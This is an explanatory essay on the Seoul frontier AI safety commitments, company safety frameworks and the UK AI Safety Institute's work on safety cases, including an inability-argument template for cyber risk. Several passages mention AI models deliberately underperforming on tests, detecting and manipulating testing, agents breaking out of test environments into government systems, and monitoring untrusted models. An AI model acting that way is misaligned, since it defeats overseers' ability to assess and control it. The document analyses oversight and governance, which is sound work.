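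Under paragraph VII, each company decides how much detail is enough and what is too sensitive to publish, and nobody can overrule it. The paragraph can also be read as requiring the first company to be more open, since transparency about how companies implement paragraph IV should perhaps include publishing the reasons for each decision they make under it. A government could have pressed companies to accept that reading.

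### The case for using safety cases to keep the commitments

In February 2025, around the time of the Paris deadline, researchers at the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) offered companies help with their frameworks. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) summarised how companies, governments and researchers thought a good framework should be written. *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025) argued that safety cases can support the Seoul commitments.

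In Buhl and colleagues' view, a framework sets conditions for all of a company's models, so someone still has to show that a particular model meets them, and a safety case is one way to do so.

This argument depends most on paragraph IV. "Residual risks would stay below the thresholds" is already a claim about a particular model, and would be a reasonable main claim for a safety case. Paragraph II makes the claim specific by requiring the company to define the threshold in advance. The evidence would come from the risk assessments in paragraph I and the safeguards in paragraph III. For the company in the example, the safety case would consist of the missing steps between "four networks out of twenty" and the vice-president's approval.

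Safety cases could also help companies meet paragraphs V and VIII. AISI suggests that a developer could send its safety case to a third party for red-teaming, which would give the developer something to report under paragraph VIII. AISI also describes an incident team responding to a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) posted on social media. If the safety case already covers such jailbreaks, the team can check whether the existing safeguards are enough. Without a safety case, the team would have to reconstruct why the company thought the model was safe. Companies promised this kind of monitoring in paragraph V.

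The commitments do not require a safety case. A company needs reasons to honestly assess that the remaining risk is below a threshold, but it could make that assessment without writing them down. A safety case has to set out the reasons so that somebody else can check them. The AISI researchers wrote only that safety cases "can help".

If paragraph IV required full safety cases, it would also stop companies from continuing to develop any model that had reached a threshold. According to Buhl and colleagues, nobody can yet write "full and correct safety cases", because nobody knows how to write robust arguments that frontier systems are safe. It is hard to believe that 16 companies knowingly agreed to such a requirement. Requiring rough safety cases would have been more realistic, since *Safety cases for frontier AI* concludes that companies can already produce "rudimentary" ones from their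 existing frameworks.

The commitments may make safety cases easier to write. AISI lists how to specify the main claim as an open problem. A company with a measurable threshold has already done part of this work, though it still has to show that staying below the threshold means the model is safe enough.

### What governments agreed at Seoul

The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the three texts that governments themselves signed at the summit. None of them contains the term "safety case" or a request that developers demonstrate or justify the safety of a model.

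In the Seoul Declaration, leaders of ten countries and the European Union recognised the "particular responsibility" of organisations that develop and deploy frontier AI, and wrote that they "note the Frontier AI Safety Commitments". Six months earlier at Bletchley, a larger group had written of a "particularly strong responsibility for ensuring the safety" of these systems, so the wording became slightly weaker. Noting the commitments is also weaker than endorsing them or offering to check whether companies keep them.

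The same leaders signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) and acknowledged the need for a "reliable, interdisciplinary, and reproducible body of evidence". Reviewers of safety cases would want similar evidence, but the leaders wanted it "to inform policy efforts" of their own. They planned to share tests, data and information about models among their safety institutes, which would help an institute judge a company's argument, although they didn't give any institute that job.

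The most detailed text is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed on 22 May. They recognised their growing role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of models that could pose severe risks. They also listed factors for assessment: a model's capabilities, limitations and tendencies, how well its safeguards resist attack, foreseeable misuse, how many people it reaches, and the larger system it may become part of. A safety case for a general-purpose model would have to deal with nearly everything on this list, but the ministers wrote only that assessors "may" consider these factors, and they did not mention who would draw the conclusion.

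The ministers intended to work with companies, academics and civil society to set thresholds by identifying when risks would be severe without safeguards. Their two examples were a model that substantially helps terrorists or other non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and one that can evade human oversight. They hoped to have proposals ready before the summit in France. Michelle Donelan said in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would "set thresholds where risks become severe".

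Shared thresholds would have fixed a serious weakness in the companies' commitments. If each company sets its own threshold, one can allow ten networks and another fifteen, and both can truthfully report staying below their limits. With a common threshold, the public could at least compare their claims. By the deadline, however, the governments seem to have turned to other priorities. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that rhetoric at the Paris summit emphasised AI's benefits over its risks, which also raised doubts about the future of the commitments.

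### Criticism and replies

One complaint was that companies could break their promises without penalty. Computer Weekly's news report *AI Seoul Summit* pointed to the exception for sensitive information in paragraph VII and to a bad precedent. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to let AISI test their models before release, but Politico reported in late April that three of them had not yet given it access.

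The magazine asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were enough, given this record, and when it would push for mandatory ones. A spokesperson answered neither question, saying that the agreements "speak for themselves" and set a precedent for global standards.

Some of the people the government quoted in support of the commitments made a better case for them. Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but wrote that it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought the commitments would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected them to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. So the best defence of the commitments was that they were a first step, which can be checked against what happened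 next.

### Who published a framework, and what was in it

01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined the original 16 companies. The UK government last added organisations to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, days before the deadline.

By December 2025, eight of the 20 signatories had not published a safety framework, which was the easiest promise to check. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung, whose framework was for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight, including all three Chinese signatories. The *International AI Safety Report 2025*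 adds that companies had been inconsistent about keeping earlier voluntary promises, doing best on measures such as watermarking and worst on securing model weights.

Not every published framework included what the commitments called for. In paragraph IV, the companies promised that in extreme cases they would not develop or deploy a model. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies had both in their frameworks (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft). By this count, fewer than a third of the signatories had written down the whole promise that the British government had put at the top of its press release.

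METR also found no capability thresholds in the frameworks of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. This is not necessarily a breach, because the footnote to the commitments allows other kinds of threshold.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve documents against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, written for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores were to be expected, because the criteria come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades to develop their practices. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less in practice.

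Two findings bear directly on safety cases. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no way to measure them. Without a measurable limit, a company has no specific claim to defend in a safety case. Most companies also qualified their most important promises with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". They may have taken "as appropriate" from the commitments, which use it four times in eight paragraphs. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks are more useful to the companies themselves than to outsiders trying to hold them to account.

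Garfinkel was therefore partly right. Companies had published frameworks, so outsiders could compare them and show that most were vague. But the public could judge only the policies. It would have needed something like a safety case to judge whether a company was doing enough about a particular model.

The commitments also let companies change their approach if they publish their reasons. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that had weakened earlier promises without a clear justification. According to METR's *Published company policies*, Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its framework in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 after further revisions that spring. Version 3.0 weakened the company's earlier commitment to pause, which is hard to reconcile with the companies' promise, at the end of paragraph IV, to hold back a model that they could not make safe enough.

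The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026), an assessment of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, recommends that Anthropic reverse changes in version 3.0. The Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, but thought these still had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules on who decides.

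Hendrycks's prediction about regulation has held up better. Companies that sign the European code of practice must give the AI Office a framework. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A company can avoid these fines by keeping its commitments or by including fewer of them in its framework.

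## The UK AI Safety Institute's adoption of the term, from August 2024

In August 2024, three months after the Seoul summit, the UK AI Safety Institute published a post titled "Safety cases at AISI". The interim International Scientific Report had already described safety cases, but it did not represent any government's view. The AISI post gave a government body's definition of the term for frontier AI and called safety cases "an important (but not the only) part" of a developer's approach to safety. AISI announced research into what future safety cases might look like, but did not ask any developer to write one.

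This was probably the Institute's first public use of the term. Its founding paper of November 2023 does not contain it, and neither does UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), which the Institute's chair wrote just before the Seoul summit. He described a team of more than 30 technical researchers who tested models and had released free testing software. He expected the next challenge to be AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. He also wrote that many risks come from how people deploy a model. British safety cases cover a given use in a given environment for that reason, but he used the point to introduce a programme for making society more resilient.

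Some of the Institute's staff had probably come across the term by then, because the Institute provided the secretariat for the interim report. Geoffrey Irving, one of the research directors named in the progress report, later co-wrote the Institute's work on safety cases.

### Why tests would stop being enough

The Institute adopted the term mainly because capability tests would not support a safety argument indefinitely. They were enough in 2024 only because models were too weak to pose the most severe risks. For example, if a model loses track of a plan after a few minutes, its developer can argue that it is safe without establishing whether it would deceive them given the chance.

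A much more capable model might pass the same tests. Its developer would then need another argument, for example that monitoring and restrictions would stop the model even if it tried to do harm, which capability tests cannot show.

AISI also thought safety cases suited a field where companies approached safety differently and methods changed quickly, because each developer could write an argument about its own technology. Transport officials had chosen them for self-driving cars for much the same reason.

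In practice there is no clear point at which one kind of argument has to replace the other. The Institute wrote in *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, a later summary of its research, that confidence in a test-based argument should fall as a model's results approach the danger threshold. The tests may not be realistic, the threshold may be in the wrong place, or the model may have held back. These doubts matter far more for a model that falls just short of the threshold than for one that fails nearly everything.

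### What the Institute borrowed

The Institute took its definition from the Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, but its shorter version allowed a safety case for a "training" context as well as a deployment. A developer could therefore write one before a training run, the point at which the October 2023 paper had called on companies to justify going ahead.

The Institute borrowed much less of the practice around the definition. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which compares frontier AI safety cases with established ones, engineers in safety-critical industries maintain a safety case from the start of development until they decommission the system. Defence projects also have people whose job is to accept or reject the case. The Institute did not propose anyone for that job in frontier AI.

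The Institute's other borrowings came from two companies, Anthropic ("affirmative cases") and Google DeepMind ("safety case with red team validation"). It called their plans to use safety cases for frontier models "a positive development". British regulators had decades of experience with safety cases, but the two companies the Institute could cite as already having such plans were American-owned.

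### Sketches and obstacles

The Institute said that it was "not yet possible to build full safety cases" for the risks of models significantly more advanced than those of 2024. It therefore planned to write sketches, which set out the argument and evidence that a developer might one day use for a particular safety method, with guesses where the evidence does not exist yet.

A developer might argue that it can safely use an untrustworthy model to write software because a second model checks everything it produces. AISI would want a sketch of this argument to specify where the model works, what the checks are and what the red team may do. A red team that can try only one trick is much weaker than one that can keep adjusting its trick until something gets through. If a sketch doesn't specify what the red team may do, it is hard to criticise, because its writer can always reply that they intended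 a stronger test. However, a more detailed sketch applies to fewer systems.

The first of the three kinds of obstacle the Institute listed was unsolved research problems. Every method for measuring or limiting the risks of very capable models depended on open scientific questions, so anyone writing a safety case had to assume the results of experiments that nobody had run.

The Institute also expected safety cases to need negative evidence, such as a red team's failure to break a safeguard. The strength of such evidence depends on the red team's skill.

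The last obstacle was disagreement among experts, which the Institute described as wide. Researchers disagreed about whether capable models would try to get around safety measures, and whether people could use other AI systems to help supervise models more capable than themselves. Some wanted mathematical proofs of safety, which most leading developers did not use. Others thought progress might stall before severe risks became possible, which would make the work unnecessary. The Institute answered that uncertainty was a reason to prepare for both outcomes.

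Safety engineers often draw their arguments as diagrams in a standard notation. The Institute was unsure how much of this structure would help, because most of the important details would depend on scientific debate about experiments.

Disagreement can be a reason to delay requiring safety cases, since a regulator would have to take sides to judge one, but it is also a reason to start research. The Institute argued that public sketches would give researchers something specific to criticise. It had already begun work with two frontier AI companies and several research groups, including Apollo Research on evaluations of models' internals and Redwood Research on controlling untrusted models.

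### From top claim to test results

The first detailed product was a template for the easier kind of argument, which Clymer and colleagues call an inability argument. Seven researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Institute published it in November 2024. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) showed how a developer could argue that a model is unable to cause unacceptable harm through cyberattacks. The Institute pointed out that companies already make this kind of argument implicitly whenever they cite capability tests as a reason to think a model is safe.

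The template splits a broad claim into narrower ones until each can rest on evidence. Suppose a company wants to sell access to a new model:

1. Deploying the model poses no unacceptable risk. Goemans and colleagues left this claim outside the template, along with the decision about what counts as unacceptable. They chose wording over a number because nobody could reliably calculate a numerical risk.
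2. It poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The company would need separate arguments for other dangers, such as biological weapons and loss of control, and a reason to think that several acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one.
3. Neither familiar nor novel kinds of cyberattack pose an unacceptable risk. Testers can check a model's skill at familiar attacks. For novel ones, the company would monitor the model after release, revise the safety case if a new threat appeared, and keep an emergency plan for taking the model offline.
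4. The model does not help attackers in any of the specific scenarios that matter. Each scenario has an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as a power grid, as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
5. The model does not lift the non-expert to the apprentice's score on two sets of hacking puzzles, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. Each puzzle hides a piece of text that the player can reach only by breaking in, so a computer can mark the answer.
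6. This holds for each way of running the test that matters. The model might work alone, work with hints from a tester, or assist a human volunteer.
7. The test results are correct, and the testers drew out everything the model could do.

The argument first uses numbers at its fifth step. Suppose that non-experts with only an internet search solve five of 50 puzzles and apprentices solve 20. The claim still holds if non-experts with the model solve nine, but if they solve 22, the company has to abandon this argument and show that its safeguards are good enough.

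For the last step, testers would improve their prompts over several rounds, give the model tools such as a web browser, and train it further on examples of successful hacking. They would stop when more effort brought little improvement and they knew of no technique likely to raise the score by much. An independent reviewer would then check their records.

### The assumptions that carry the argument

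Goemans and colleagues marked three claims in the template as assumptions "unsupported by evidence". One, that every attack is either familiar or novel, must be true because the two categories cover every case. The other two could be false. One of these is that the hacking puzzles are a fair test if the choice of puzzles and the pass mark are both sound. The other is that tests can understate a model's ability only if the testers did not try hard enough or the model deliberately underperformed.

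Three further assumptions have some evidence behind them, but the argument depends on them more heavily. The first is that a model which cannot help with the easiest attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. This is reasonable for people, but a model may not find the same tasks hard that people do. It might be poor at a simple attack that takes many steps and very good at spotting an obscure flaw in a million lines of code.

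Second, puzzles stand in for real attacks. The company could check this by comparing the scores of real non-experts and apprentices, but a paid volunteer in a study may not try as hard as a criminal. Testers might also be tempted to pick puzzles the model does badly on, so that the company can release it.

The third is that the testers brought out the model's full ability. A hostile state might train the model on a private collection of software flaws, and its version would then be more capable than the one the company tested. Goemans and colleagues suggested setting the capability threshold low enough to allow for this.

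The template also includes an argument about novel attacks, which is not an inability argument. Nobody can test a model for attacks that nobody has thought of, so the company has to rely on noticing them and reacting in time. Goemans and colleagues recognised that harm might come too quickly for the company to react, and that it would have strong reasons not to withdraw a profitable product. A company that has published the model's weights cannot withdraw the model.

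Goemans and colleagues also noted that the template measures whether a model makes an attacker more skilled, not how many more attacks it makes possible. A model that let an apprentice attack 500 hospitals a week instead of one could therefore pass. The template also treats every claim as either true or false. If a company were 95% sure of each of six independent claims, the chance that all six were true would be about 74%. Goemans and colleagues proposed that future versions give each claim a probability and carry the uncertainty through to the top-level claim.

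The template quickly became outdated for the most capable systems. Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that models in 2024 could underperform on purpose. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) described AI as a technology that "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". According to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, AI agents have broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. The developer of such an agent could hardly argue that it is too weak to help an amateur hacker. Its safety case would have to rest mainly on safeguards, and the Institute said in 2024 that it was still working out how to make that kind of argument.

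### A research programme and a requirement

The August 2024 post did not require safety cases. It did not specify who had to write one, when, or for whom, or what would happen if it was poor. The Institute offered to red-team researchers' draft safety cases, called sketches, but did not offer to judge a company's argument for a model the company was about to release. This was consistent with the Institute's founding paper, which had ruled out any responsibility for release decisions.

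The template did not change this. The Institute wanted organisations to "begin applying templates like this one to real systems" and asked any that did so to get in touch. The Institute also did not say how much risk would be too much. Ministers had agreed at Seoul to work on shared thresholds, and the Institute reported only that this work was still under way. Without a threshold, a developer could fill in the whole template and a reviewer would still have no agreed standard for rejecting the result.

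*Safety cases for frontier AI*, which researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI published a month before the template, went further than the Institute and argued that safety cases could be useful in government regulation as well as in companies' own decisions. The Institute worked with the same Centre on the template but presented the results as a proof of concept.

Its research still has practical value for any future requirement, because companies would have worked examples to follow.

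### The two company policies now

Google DeepMind has kept the term and made its purpose clearer. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, describes a safety case as "an assessable argument" showing how the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. The company needs one when a model reaches a "critical capability level", for example when it could help with cyberattacks enough to add severe harm. The title no longer mentions the red team, which is now one example of how staff might test safeguards.

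The safety case supplements an assessment of the residual risk. Before the company releases the model outside Google, its internal "appropriate governance function" has to find that risk acceptable. For models that could speed up AI research to a critical degree, the rule also covers risky uses inside Google, but not further development. Staff may update the safety case after release if they learn of new incidents, and they must send important changes back for review.

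This gives the safety case a reviewer who can reject it, which the Seoul commitments did not require, but the reviewer works for the company. Google DeepMind aims to tell governments if a model poses a serious unmitigated danger to the public. It lists information about the model, test results and plans for safeguards as examples of what it might share, but not the safety case.

Google DeepMind also does not ask for a safety case where the Institute's template would apply. If tests show that a model is below every threshold, the company deems its risk acceptable. It could therefore accept a model's risk on the basis of a weak or careless test, without anyone having to argue that the test was good.

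In judging the remaining risk, staff may also consider whether another company already sells a model with the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards, since a further model then adds less danger. An offshore inspector would find this provision strange. The reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every company used it, each could point to the others, and the total risk could rise without anyone having to justify the increase.

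Anthropic moved the other way in October 2024, when it began to require an "affirmative case" that each model was far enough from its danger thresholds. This is an inability argument under another name, and Anthropic said that safety case methods had inspired its new process. It was still using the term on 10 February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) wrote that a model able to automate a certain amount of AI research would need an affirmative case identifying the main risks of its pursuing goals of its own and explaining how the company had reduced them. The company judged that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was not that capable, but found that level of capability increasingly difficult to rule out and the assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

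Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, "affirmative case" and "safety case" appear only in the list of past changes, but the idea remains. For each dangerous ability, Anthropic recommends that a developer "make a strong argument" that the harm will not become significantly more likely. It would also like outside bodies to decide which developers must make such arguments and which arguments are adequate, so the recommendation includes an independent reviewer, as Britain's offshore regime does.

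However, Anthropic addresses these recommendations to the whole industry and says it cannot "unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following them. It reasons that if one careful company paused while its rivals went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors with a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, it promises to require a strong argument and to delay the model until it has one. If all its competitors at that level can make strong arguments, it promises to match their efforts to reduce risk.

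Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must give the company's reasoning about the remaining risk from each threat and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the assessment is good enough. If a report covers a model above the research threshold and its public version omits important information, an outside reviewer without financial ties to the company must see the omitted parts and publish an opinion. The reviewer can disagree with Anthropic in public but cannot stop a release.

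These reports give outsiders more of the company's reasoning than Google DeepMind's safety cases do, because Google DeepMind does not promise to publish them. But the reports are in one respect further from a British safety case, which has to show that a system is acceptably safe. A Risk Report can conclude that the risk is high and that the company should go ahead because its competitors will.

### After the change of name

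The Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. It continued its work on safety cases, and around the same time its researchers argued that companies could use them to meet the Seoul commitments.

In May 2025 the Institute's alignment team, which works on AI systems that might pursue harmful goals outside human control, built its research plan around safety case sketches. The Institute warned that no known technical measure would remain reliable once AI surpassed people at most intellectual work. The team planned to write out the safety argument for a promising method and look for unsupported steps. It hoped to turn many of these gaps into well-defined problems that specialists in existing fields, such as theoretical computer science, could work on. The sketches are meant for researchers looking for a problem to solve, unlike an offshore operator's safety case, which is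 written for an inspector.

The Institute did not start asking companies for safety cases either. In October 2026 it set out practices that it thought developers urgently needed because progress had outpaced several existing ways of managing risk. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) stated that the Institute was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". The Institute offered its expertise to an industry-led effort whose results could later inform formal standards.

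The strongest British demand came from Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, whose report of 18 November 2026 listed ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety. None has "safety case" in its title, but four correspond to parts of a safety case. Britain has no definition of acceptable risk, does not require evidence of safety before a release, has no independent check on companies' safety claims, and lacks the power to halt a deployment. The MPs praised the Institute's research but pointed out that it is not a regulator, so companies are not obliged to act when its assessment of a model differs from theirs. The committee wants the government, answerable to Parliament, to decide which risks are acceptable.
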